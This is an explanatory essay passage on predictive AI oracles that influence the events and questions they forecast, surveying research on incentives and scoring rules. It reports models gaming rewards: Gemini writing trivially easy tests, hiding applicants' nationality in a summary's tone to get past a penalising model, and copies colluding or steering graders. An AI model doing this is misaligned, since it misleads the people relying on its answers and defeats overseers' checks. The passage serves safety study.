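Honesty also wouldn't determine which of several fixed points an oracle reports. An oracle that wants the best score picks the most predictable one, but an honest oracle has no preference among them, so its choice must depend on something else about it.

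Rubi and Johannes would most like an oracle that is blind to all its effects, but they think training is unlikely to produce one by default. They are more hopeful about per-question oracles. When a reader commented that oracles would obviously be per-question by default, one of them replied that this was more likely than not, but that nothing in training pushes a model towards it and no one could yet test for it.

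### Copies that decide alike

Rubi and Johannes warn that even a per-question oracle might give up accuracy to make later questions easier, if it treats its own decision as evidence of what other copies of it will decide. In the restaurant example, exaggerating worsens a copy's score by 0.04, and getting an easier question improves it by 0.2025. If every copy exaggerates, and this reliably brings the next copy an easier question, each copy's score improves by 0.1625 overall. A copy that expects the others to decide as it does may therefore exaggerate, even though its objective covers only its own question.

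One objection to this reasoning is that by the time a copy reads its question, the previous copy has already acted, so nothing the new copy does can make its own question easier. To cooperate, it would have to follow the policy that is best for all the copies even when it could do better by breaking it. Cooperation is easier to explain if more questions are answered before the first one is settled, because later copies can then help the first prediction come true. Rubi and Johannes think the danger is greatest in this case.

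*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that copies of one system will collude because they are likely to share the same goals. Per-question oracles don't quite share a goal, since each seeks a good score for itself. They would cooperate only if they reasoned about each other in this way, or if training happened to produce the same behaviour. An oracle that reasons this way gives ordinary answers to questions about past events, so its training record wouldn't reveal the reasoning.

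### Experiments with short-sighted learners

Hudson lists four ways in which an AI could come to use its influence, even if nobody deliberately trains it to:

1. The AI searches through possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to.
2. Something besides gradient descent selects among AIs, such as economic competition or a training method that keeps the best performers.
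3. An AI that has seen only historical data generalises badly when it moves to a setting where its predictions can change the outcome.
4. Developers create powerful AIs by some process other than gradient-based training.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already tested the effect of keeping the best performers. Their programs were tiny even for the time, but the experiments are still useful because they separate what a learner's own reward encourages from what the whole training process selects for.

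In one experiment, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best honest answer was always zero for both. But if the program answered more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. This answer added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but made the next question easier.

The other experiment was a game in which a learner played against its own previous move:

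| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round. But a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperating is like exaggerating to the restaurant owner, because it lowers the reward now and raises it in the next round. Krueger and colleagues trained each learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected.

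Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations with frequent replacement often ended up cooperating. Each learner's own training still favoured defection, but habitual cooperators scored better than habitual defectors when the program compared them. The prediction experiment had a similar result: programs gave worse answers in one round to make the next round easier.

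A learner can also fail without any such competition. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each move from the rewards that followed it. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting, so its estimates can wrongly favour cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in much longer runs. The learner always defected unless Krueger and colleagues gave it an unusual starting point. Still, when it cooperated, it behaved much like the cooperating copies that Rubi and Johannes worry about, without reasoning about copies.

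Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. They gave each learner its own copy of the environment and moved every learner to a different copy after each step, so a learner's sacrifice improved the next round for a rival. This brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training, although groups of ten learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when learners were replaced after every step. With Q-learning, no run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour.

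The remedy didn't work in their simulation of a news site, where readers became more interested in the kinds of article they saw and came back more often if they liked the top one. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. The site often ended up with a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Swapping did little to slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the site developed different readerships, so what worked on one copy might not work on another.

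We can't infer from these experiments how often large models behave this way, because the researchers designed each environment so that influence would increase reward and be easy to discover. But the experiments show that rewarding each answer separately doesn't guarantee a system that tries to do well only on the current question. A company that tries several versions of an oracle on its customers and keeps the one with the best record is also selecting for performance across questions, even if it trained each version one question at a time.

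### Forecasters trained on outcomes

The next table compares how much influence an answer can have in several current or proposed kinds of training.

| Training | Can an answer affect later questions or inputs? | Can it affect the outcome or the grader? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of events that are already over | No | No |
| Forecasts of events that are still open | Not if the questions are chosen independently | Only if someone acts on the forecast |
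| Long conversations that users rate | Yes | Yes |
| MONA, which rewards each step separately | Yes, but the earlier step gets no credit | Yes, within a step |
| Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed dataset | No | No |

Most developers of AI forecasters use events that are already over. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues had a model write several forecasts for each of many settled Polymarket questions, using only information from before a cutoff date. A program ranked the forecasts by how close they came to the outcome. If the event didn't happen, for example, 5% ranked above 10%. The researchers then trained the model on these rankings, and trained comparison models on random rankings to check that any improvement came from the outcomes and not just from seeing more text.

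*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) adapts reinforcement learning from maths and coding to world events. The researchers tested their forecasters on 1,265 Polymarket questions, giving them news headlines from before each prediction date. They took care to keep later news out, because a model that sees it can score well without being able to forecast.

During this kind of training, influence can't improve the score, so Christiano's argument applies in full. That can change once the system is in use. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that its system could make a meaningful profit on prediction markets. A forecaster that places large enough bets moves the market price, which other people read as a forecast. It would then be influencing readers for the first time, and its training would give no evidence of how it would behave.

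Han and colleagues' *FutureWorld* system trains a model on unresolved events. They wanted the model to learn how to search for information, which it can't do if developers hand it a fixed set of articles. The model's answers don't determine the next day's questions, but they could affect the outcomes if people saw them and reacted. Han and colleagues also describe another live system that bases rewards on how well the forecasting process meets a list of criteria, instead of on the final outcome. A forecaster in that system could gain by appearing careful to the grader.

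Even when forecasts are published, whether training rewards influence depends on the exact method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* uses a method called GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and rewards each one for beating the group's average. Suppose the newspaper published one of these answers and then graded all of them against what happened to the bank. If the published answer frightened depositors into a run, every answer in the group would be graded against that same run. The published answer would get no special credit for causing it, although an answer close to 100% would still probably score best. If the developer instead published each answer separately and compared the results, an answer could be rewarded for its influence.

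### Long conversations and MONA

A chatbot that learns from long conversations is in a very different position. Its first reply affects what the user says next, and its later replies affect how the user feels when rating the conversation. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it to exploit both effects, because it adds up the rewards from the whole conversation, often giving later ones less weight. If each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the total is

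r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A per-question answerer has a γ of zero. In the restaurant example, exaggerating to 90% pays when

0.2025 γδ > 0.04

where δ is again the increase in the chance of an easier question. With γ at 0.9, the exaggeration has to raise that chance by about 22 percentage points, and with γ at 0.5, by about 40. If γ is below about 0.2, this exaggeration doesn't pay even if it is certain to change the question. Smaller exaggerations can still pay, however, and only a γ of zero removes the incentive completely.

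Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method on this principle called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The AI is rewarded for one step at a time, so it gets no credit for what an early step makes possible later. An overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help with longer tasks. The AI can then still carry out long plans, but only plans that make sense to the overseer.

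In an experiment comparing ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a program and then write a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The result held on average over ten training runs. This is the closest experiment to question shaping in a language model, because the model set its own next question and ordinary training taught it to choose an easy one.

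In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up data in which nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the decisions.

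The researchers once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and it still hid the information. They suspect it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The penalty therefore may not explain why the model used a hidden signal, but the comparison still shows that ordinary training taught it to pass information from one step to the next and MONA didn't.

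MONA depends on the overseer judging a step before seeing its results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the first model learned to signal nationality to that copy. Scoring an oracle's predictions raises a similar problem, because the score depends on something that happens after the answer. If developers instead grade the oracle on how sensible its forecast looks, it can gain by impressing the grader.

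Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they acknowledge that it still has an incentive to control the current reward and the overseer's approval. The method therefore does nothing to prevent flattery in a single reply. It also doesn't guarantee that an AI will avoid long-term schemes, since the AI might have learned to favor them elsewhere. Because MONA rules out good plans that the overseer can't understand, the researchers don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think monitoring is enough. They published the paper in January 2025, before the agent incidents that Bengio describes.

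Developers could also accidentally undo MONA's benefit by training several models with it and keeping the one with the highest total reward. This would again select for long-term success, much as population-based training did in the game.

### Scientist AI

The developers of Scientist AI want to avoid this kind of selection altogether. Under their rule, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, training must never depend on the effects of the model's answers. The rule also applies to choosing which version of the model to keep. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as high intelligence with little ability to act and little tendency to pursue goals.

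The model learns from a fixed dataset. A program labels most of the text in it as something that a particular person or publication claimed, and states as plain fact only things like direct measurements and proofs. The model should then learn that a columnist predicted a bank run, without learning to write like the columnist or to assume that the prediction was right. Its task is to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given everything in the dataset.

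Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect a harmless result. The first is that training doesn't push the model towards influence. The second is that a seriously dangerous model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and few possible models would do that by chance. For example, suppose a harmful plan needs 20 answers to be wrong in a particular direction, and each has a 50% chance of being wrong that way. Only about one model in a million would get all 20 wrong. They prove an upper limit on the chance of ending up with a dangerous model, provided that dangerous models are rare and that training doesn't favour them by accident.

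The argument from rarity does little to rule out the gains described earlier, because a single exaggerated forecast can start a bank run, and the restaurant owner can lose her backup supplier over one misleading answer. In such cases, the case for Scientist AI rests on training not pushing the model to seek these gains, and on a separate safeguard. The safeguard has the model estimate how much more harm releasing an answer would cause than withholding it, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. It could stop an alarming forecast about a bank, but only if the model predicts the panic correctly.

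No one has yet shown that the whole design works in practice. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling program must do but don't provide a finished one. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the approach but argues that a system built around such a model would still need independent checks and controls on what it can do.

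A fixed dataset also goes out of date. If developers add news from after an earlier version went into use, some of it will describe events that the earlier version's answers helped to cause. The new version would still get no reward for making events predictable. But repeated updates could move the forecasts towards a fixed point, as they did for the newspaper, without anyone having decided whether the forecast for the banks should end up at 10% or 90%.

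## What a scoring rule for a single answerer can and cannot repair

Developers who can't be sure what training will produce could try to change the scoring rule so that influence no longer raises the oracle's score. An honest oracle scores better on easy questions and predictable events, so it can gain by seeking them. The obvious fix is a proper scoring rule that gives an honest oracle the same expected score however hard the question is.

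### Why no strictly proper rule pays the same for every question

The grader doesn't know how hard a question is, but could try to infer it from the report. Suppose the oracle gets the negative Brier score plus a bonus of r(1 − r), which is the expected loss of an honest report r. An honest oracle then scores zero on average, whatever the true probability. But the oracle now does best by making the question look harder than it is. If the true probability is 90%, for example, a report of 70% scores −0.09 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.08 on average.

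Every other attempt fails too. The reason lies in a theorem that the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007, and on which Oesterheld and colleagues base most of their proofs. Write G(q) for the expected score of an honest report when the event has probability q. A rule is strictly proper exactly when its expected score has the form

S(r, q) = G(r) + g(r)(q − r)

where G is strictly convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards everywhere, and g is the slope of G. For the negative Brier score, G(q) is −q(1 − q), which is lowest at 50%, and g(r) is 2r − 1.

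G has to bend upwards because of how expected scores vary with the true probability, q. A fixed report's expected score is q times one number plus 1 − q times another, which is a straight line. If honesty is always best, the honest score at each q is the height of the highest line there, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines can only bend upwards. If that edge were flat, the line for a report of 50% would have to be flat too, because it touches the edge in the middle and never rises above it. An oracle could then answer 50% to every question and do as well as an honest one.

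The curvature of G that rewards an oracle for learning more also rewards it for getting easier questions. A flat rule would remove both rewards.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

A rule that can't remove the incentive may still limit the damage. Suppose again that publishing a report r gives the event a probability of f(r). Oesterheld and colleagues work out how far the best report can be from the resulting probability. With two outcomes, and unless the best report is 0 or 1, it satisfies

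r − f(r) = f′(r) × g(r) / g′(r)

The factor f′(r) is the oracle's influence: how many percentage points the true probability moves when the report moves by one point. A rain forecast doesn't change the chance of rain, so both the influence and the gap are zero.

The steepness g(r) is the oracle's stake in the event, meaning the difference between its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, a report of 80% loses 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the stake is 0.6. After making this report, the oracle gains if the event becomes more likely, like someone who has bet on it.

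The larger the curvature g′(r), the more the answerer loses by misreporting. A small misreport of size d lowers its expected score by about ½g′(r)d². Under the Brier score the curvature is always 2, so the loss is d².

If the influence is never more than L, the gap between the best report and the truth can't exceed L times the largest absolute value of g/g′. This limit is L/2 for the Brier score and about 0.22L for the logarithmic score. If an oracle is so obscure that raising its forecast by 50 percentage points raises the true probability by only one point, its influence is 0.02. Its best report is then within one point of the truth under the Brier score and within half a point under the logarithmic score. At an influence of 0.25, the limits are 12.5 and about 5.6 points.

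In Chan's drift model, with a pull of 0.2 and an initial probability of 70%, the best report is about 77% under the Brier score and about 75% under the logarithmic score. Reporting 75% moves the probability to 71%.

An oracle can have a large effect on the world even when the gap between its forecast and the resulting probability is small. Oesterheld and colleagues construct an event whose probability nearly matches the forecast up to 80% and then stays at 80%. The only fully accurate forecast is 80%, which has a Brier loss of 0.16. In their numerical example, a forecast of 0% reduces the event's probability to 2.4% and has a loss of 0.024, so the oracle does best by forecasting 0%. That forecast is wrong by only 2.4 points, but it makes a probable event rare. They prove that some case of this kind exists for every strictly proper rule.

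### A repair for two outcomes

To shrink the gap, a rule needs a stake that is small compared with the rate at which it changes. Oesterheld and colleagues get this from the exponential function, whose growth is always the same multiple of its value. If the stake is

g(r) = exp(Kr)

then g/g′ is 1/K for every report, and the gap can't exceed L/K. A developer who knows that the influence is at most 0.5 and wants the forecast to be within one point of the truth can set K to 50. She doesn't need to know how readers will react, only how strongly they could.

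The drawback is that some questions become far more important than others. With K at 50, misreporting by one percentage point lowers the oracle's expected score about 4,200 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. For true probabilities of 75% and 25%, the ratio is about 72 billion. A human expert paid this way would have cents at stake on some forecasts and millions on others. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI trained on such a score may forecast much worse near one-half than near two-thirds. They also prove that any rule with the same guarantee has a disparity that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even if every probability is between 25% and 75%.

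The repair also leaves the oracle preferring some fixed points over others. In the bank example, the influence reaches about 1.25, so keeping the error within one percentage point requires a K of about 125. The newspaper's AI then does best by reporting a 91% chance of a run, and the true chance is also about 91%. If the newspaper reverses the rule, so that the stake is always negative, the best report is about 9.5% and the true chance is 9.8%. Both forecasts are accurate, and which one depositors read depends on which outcome the developer happened to label "yes".

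### Why the repair fails for three outcomes

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose an oracle forecasts an election in which Adams leads Baker and Clark. It could overstate Baker's chances relative to Clark's. This may not make the forecast itself look more certain, but if it sends worried voters to Adams, the result becomes easier to predict.

A rule can deter this only if it also punishes misreports that shift probability between Baker and Clark, and it can't punish them strongly enough everywhere, for a geometric reason. Each possible forecast is a point in a triangle with a candidate at each corner, and the honest score is the height of a surface above that point. Contour lines connect forecasts with the same honest score. When a forecast moves along a contour, the curvature that sets the penalty equals the steepness of the surface multiplied by how tightly the contour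 bends. A rule can therefore keep the steepness small relative to the curvature only if its contours bend very tightly everywhere.

Such contours would have to be tiny loops around the lowest point of the map, so they can't fill the triangle. With two outcomes, the map is a curve above a line and has no contours to bend, so the difficulty doesn't arise.

This geometry rules out making the bound small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for three outcomes and a given limit on influence, no proper rule can guarantee an error below a certain minimum. When influence is weak, this minimum shrinks at best in proportion to the influence, so past a certain point a developer can improve the guarantee only by reducing the influence. Splitting the election into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help if the oracle adds up the three scores and its probabilities must total 100%,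 because the sum is then a proper rule for three outcomes.

Their simulations suggest how large the errors could be under ordinary scoring rules. With two outcomes and linear reactions, the largest errors reached the theoretical limits for any influence up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the errors shrank, partly because the event followed the forecast more closely. In the five-outcome simulation, which produced results for 948 random reactions, half of the best reports had errors equivalent to moving more than about 5 percentage points of probability from one answer to another, and a quarter had errors equivalent to moving more than about 10.

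In most of the five-outcome cases the limit was far above the actual error, and the strength of the influence was only weakly correlated with the error (0.31). The error also depended on where the fixed point was. A developer who knows how much influence an oracle has can therefore work out the largest error it could make, but can't say much about the typical size of its errors. The simulated reactions were random and included many in which the forecast had a strong effect, so real forecasts of the weather or of distant elections should have much smaller errors.

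### Fixed pay and audits

Chan instead assumes that someone can audit a forecast and fine the forecaster for misreporting, as a court might demand a bank's documents to find out whether it published a figure it knew was false. The further the report is from the true probability p, the more likely the audit is to detect the misreport.

Adding such fines to a strictly proper rule helps but never makes honesty exactly optimal. Suppose the expected fine is half of A times (r − p)². In the drift model, the best report under the Brier score becomes

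r = p + α(2p − 1)/(A + 2 − 4α)

With a pull of 0.2 and a true probability of 70%, the exaggeration is 6.7 points without audits, 2.5 points if A is 2, and 0.7 points if A is 10. It never reaches zero because the expected fine, like the Brier penalty, grows only with the square of the exaggeration.

Chan therefore drops the accuracy score and pays the forecaster a fixed amount, regardless of her report or the outcome, minus any fine. Her report now affects only the expected fine, which is smallest when she reports p, so even a small fine makes honest reporting her best choice. This is consistent with the theorem about flat rules because the incentive to be honest comes entirely from the audit.

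In Chan's model, an honest report gives the probability before anyone hears the forecast. In his reversion model, an honest forecast of 70% would therefore pass the audit even though announcing it lowers the chance to 66.8%. An auditor who wanted accurate forecasts would have to compare the report with the probability after publication, which requires knowing how readers react.

Chan doubts that his solution works for algorithms. A salary and the threat of a fine make sense for a human expert, but he doesn't know how anyone would penalize an AI after an audit. His model also assumes that the auditor has some access to the true probability, but a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one. An auditor could examine an AI's written reasoning or internal activity, the nearest equivalent to a human expert's private papers, but the self-justifying reasoning in Williams and colleagues'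 experiments would have misled an auditor. Chan adds that forecasters may have to work to learn the probabilities, and that a good rule should reward this work. Fixed pay rewards it only if the audit also punishes ignorance.

### Forecasters who can sabotage the outcome

Human forecasters can often act on the events they predict. Shi, Conitzer and Guo's *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009) gives the example of a company that runs a market on whether it will release a product successfully. An employee who has predicted failure would profit from sabotaging the release. Shi and colleagues look for "principal-aligned" rules, under which nobody can improve their score by doing something the organiser doesn't want.

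A bonus for success can remove the employee's incentive to sabotage the product. If she reports a 20% chance of success, her Brier loss is 0.64 if the product succeeds and 0.04 if it fails, so sabotage is worth up to 0.60 to her. If the company also gives everyone one point when the product succeeds, she gets 0.36 for success and −0.04 for failure. In general, if she reports a probability r, she gets 2r more for success than for failure, so she never gains from sabotage. The rule is still proper because the bonus doesn't depend on her report.

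Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that with n forecasters, a rule that discourages sabotage makes the organiser pay, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as a rule that ignores it. That matters to a company with 500 employees but probably not to a developer, who can give an AI as many points as she likes.

An oracle can't sabotage a product launch, but its forecast can have a similar effect, and here too a bonus changes which effects raise its score. If the newspaper gives its AI one point whenever the bank survives, the highest-scoring forecast in the bank example falls from 100% to about 2%, and the true chance of a run is then about 8%. The forecast is still wrong, but it helps the bank. Likewise, a point for avoiding the outbreak would make it worthwhile for the health ministry's oracle to report 60% and trigger the vaccinations.

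The organiser has to know which outcome is better, and that is harder to judge for a court ruling or a change of government than for a bank run. The bonus also gives the oracle a reason to bring about a particular state of the world, which people who build an AI that only answers questions are usually trying to avoid.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

Sometimes the expert can't affect the event but cares what people decide after hearing the forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the weather forecaster about rain and will book the hall if the chance is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

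Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 40% or higher. She pays him by the Brier score, and a booking is worth 0.1 points to the forecaster. If the true chance of rain is 35%, reporting 40% loses him an expected 0.0025 points on the Brier score but gains him 0.1 from the booking. He gains from exaggerating whenever the true chance is between about 8% and 40%.

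Boutilier subtracts the forecaster's benefit from his score. The mayor deducts 0.1 points whenever she books the hall, which cancels his gain and leaves him with the Brier score alone. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for such a forecaster has this form, a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her cutoff, only promise to make the right deduction for whichever place she chooses. She may also have to pay him a fee, since a forecaster who expects to lose money can refuse to take part.

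The mayor needs to know what the booking is worth to the forecaster. If she deducts only 0.08, he still gains 0.02 from a booking and will exaggerate when the true chance is within 14 points of the cutoff. Boutilier proves that if she knows each benefit to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. Boutilier also points out that the forecaster is most tempted to lie near the cutoff, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the two places and so loses little. She can reduce that loss further by making the score more sensitive there. If she multiplied the Brier score by ten, he would exaggerate only within about 4.5 points of the cutoff.

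### Later questions and persuadable graders

These papers don't cover an oracle that shapes its later questions or persuades a human grader, so applying their rules to either case is an inference.

Boutilier's method seems to carry over best to question shaping. The restaurant owner corresponds to the mayor, and an easier next question corresponds to the kickback. If she deducted 0.2025 points whenever she next asked about Saturday's party instead of a second supplier, the oracle would gain nothing by exaggerating about the fish. In practice, she could add to the oracle's score on each question the loss she would expect from an honest answer. The rule stays proper as long as she sets this credit without looking at the oracle's report. The theorem about flat rules doesn't rule this out, because the information about difficulty doesn't come from the report.

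She needs a source for that information. She may learn from past bookings that 95% of large parties turn up, but not whether the chef will resign. The oracle could then gain by leading her towards questions that she thinks are harder than they are. Hudson proposes making answerers compete, which suggests using a rival's score as the benchmark instead.

The exponential rule would make question shaping much worse. With K at 50, an honest answer to a question that is 95% likely to resolve "yes" scores billions of times more than an honest answer to a 50% question. Exaggerating about the fish from 70% to 80% would raise the oracle's expected total score if it made the party question about 0.2 percentage points more likely, compared with 5 points under the Brier score. A developer who adopted the rule to stop an oracle from steering events would need to be confident that the oracle didn't take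 later scores into account.

A fixed reward has no such effect, since an honest answer earns the same amount on every question. But an oracle that maximizes its total reward across questions gains by keeping the owner asking.

None of the rules does much about a persuadable grader. In the museum example, the exponential rule would only bring the oracle's report closer to the probability that the curator says yes. Even the limit on the gap covers only influence that works through the reported number. An oracle that can attach an argument to its answer can change the curator's mind and still report whatever probability then scores best, without losing any score. A bonus for the better outcome doesn't help either, because the museum would have to know who painted the picture to decide which verdict to reward.

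Audits have the same weakness if the auditor judges by plausibility. An oracle with a fixed reward loses points only when the auditor objects, so it does best by reporting what the auditor already believes or can be led to believe. The museum would do better to have a laboratory test the paint on one picture in twenty, chosen at random after the oracle has answered, and to score only those answers against the results. The curator's opinion would then have no effect on the score, as with the artist's receipt, but the laboratory can settle only some attributions.

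## Scoring answerers against one another

The restaurant owner could ask an oracle what would happen if she took each of several actions, and then take the one that looks best. The oracle's answers would still determine which action she takes, even though this method seems to rule out event steering. If a forecast can change an event only by changing what she does, a forecast that already assumes a particular action cannot change the event.

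Othman and Sandholm (2010) show how an oracle can exploit this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. Suppose one of the restaurant's suppliers has a 50% chance of delivering the fish on Friday and another has a 25% chance. The owner asks about both and orders from the one with the higher forecast. She can score only that forecast, because nobody finds out whether the other supplier would have delivered.

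If the oracle is honest, she orders from the first supplier, and its expected logarithmic score is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it reports 20% for the first supplier and an honest 25% for the second, she orders from the second. Its expected score is then

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 = −0.56

The oracle gains 0.13 and the owner is half as likely to get her fish. An exaggerated forecast normally worsens the oracle's score, but this lie doesn't, because nobody ever scores it. The owner can't detect the lie from her records either, because the suppliers she uses deliver 25% of the time, as forecast.

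The same thing can happen in Hudson's hospital, where some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If doctors ask for both forecasts, the oracle does best by reporting 90% without the care and something even higher with it. The doctors then withhold the care, so they can check only the 90% forecast, which is accurate.

Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when there is one answerer and the asker always takes the best-looking action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "delivered" and "not delivered" doesn't change the scores. The asker could drop this requirement and score the answerer higher for outcomes she likes, as the newspaper did with its bonus for the bank's survival. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) develop a version in which the answerer chooses the action and scores higher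 the better the outcome. Hudson objects that the asker would have to say how much she values each outcome, which is often difficult, and that an outcome might change her values or her ability to report them.

### Choosing at random

An earlier solution, from 2011, keeps the rule symmetric but makes the asker's choice partly random. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, divide the score by the probability that the asker would take the action she took. Suppose the owner orders from the better-looking supplier 90% of the time and from the other 10% of the time. The oracle's expected score is then

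0.9 × (score on the likelier supplier)/0.9 + 0.1 × (score on the other)/0.1

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two scores. The oracle's expected score no longer depends on which supplier she favours, and understating the first supplier's chances at 20% lowers that score by 0.22.

The drawback is that the owner uses a worse supplier one time in ten, which lowers her average chance of a delivery by 2.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues prove that she has to give every action some chance of being taken, because a forecast about an action she would never take can't affect the expected score. She can make that chance smaller, but if she uses a supplier only one time in a thousand, its score is multiplied by a thousand. As the chance approaches zero, the most she might have to pay grows without limit.

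Choosing at random is tolerable when it only makes a fish delivery late, but a doctor can't withhold life-saving care because of a random number. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and that training an AI on very rare choices takes a very large amount of data.

### Subtracting a rival's score

Hudson instead has the asker consult two or more answerers. Each one's score is

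s(own report, outcome) − average of s(rival's report, outcome)

where s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule, and only the reports about the action she takes count. With two answerers, one gains exactly what the other loses, so this is zero-sum scoring. The formula itself is older. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace it to a 2004 rule by Kilgour and Gerchak for forecasts of single events. Hudson's contribution is to combine it with a choice between actions.

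The Brier score shows why the oracle no longer gains from a more predictable situation. If the true probability is q and two answerers report r₁ and r₂, the first one's expected score is its rival's loss minus its own:

[q(1 − q) + (r₂ − q)²] − [q(1 − q) + (r₁ − q)²]
= (r₂ − q)² − (r₁ − q)²

An easier question improves both answerers' accuracy by the same amount, so the question's difficulty, q(1 − q), cancels in the difference between their scores.

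When the answerers disagree, the asker in Hudson's main version believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. The next table applies this rule to the two suppliers, with logarithmic scores. Both answerers report an honest 25% for the second supplier.

| First answerer's forecast for supplier 1 | Second answerer's forecast for supplier 1 | Owner orders from | First answerer's expected score |
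|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Supplier 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | Supplier 1 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 20% | Supplier 1 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 20% | Supplier 2 | 0 |

If both answerers tell the lie that benefited a single oracle, neither gains anything, and either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Overstating a bad option fails too. If one answerer reports 60% for the second supplier, the owner orders from it and an honest rival wins by 0.25. If both overstate its chances, either can switch to an honest forecast and win, because the other's overstatement is enough to make the owner choose that supplier.

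Hudson's main theorem generalises this argument. It assumes that there are at least two answerers and that they all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no answerer can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the asker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the probabilities herself, and every answerer reports honestly about that action.

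A second theorem shows that no other kind of symmetric rule can achieve this for every possible set of preferences. The asker can add a payment that depends only on the rivals' reports, but the rest of the rule must have the form above. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. A longer account of the same research, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that the result covers only rules that always reward honesty about the action the asker takes. Without this restriction, a developer could change the scores in situations that never arise in equilibrium.

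The answerers can still lie, within limits, about actions the asker rejects. If one of them understates the second supplier's chances far enough, its rival can announce a forecast just above 50%, get that supplier chosen and win even though its own forecast is also wrong. Under the logarithmic score, this threat rules out forecasts below about 8% for the second supplier. Under the Brier score, it doesn't rule out any understatement, because even a forecast of 0% is as close to the true 25% as a forecast of 50% is.

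An asker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose randomly among them. With rival answerers, unlike in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, she only has to include actions she would be willing to risk if she knew the true probabilities. Hudson also describes a rule under which the asker takes any action on which the answerers disagree, which makes honesty about every action strictly best. But small errors would produce disagreements about every action, so the asker would choose almost at random.

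### Searching through many actions

Event steering is possible when the questioner describes an action too vaguely. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy the meal may lead him to order something cheap, which he then doesn't enjoy. To prevent this, he has to ask about each dish at each restaurant, and the list of actions can become very long.

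Instead of comparing them all, he can divide the list in half, ask what would happen if he continued the search in each half, keep the better half and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for a thousand dishes. The forecasts for each half are meaningful because the answerers can work backwards from the last comparison, where the main theorem applies, to find which dish he would end up with.

Early answers in this search affect which questions come later, which would normally give answerers a reason to shape the questions. Hudson's proof removes that reason by leaving out the optional payment based on rivals' reports. Every later comparison is then worth zero to each answerer in equilibrium, so none of them gains by steering the diner towards a particular half. With a powerful enough predictor, the diner can shorten the search to one comparison by first asking which dish he will choose, then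 comparing that dish with all the rest.

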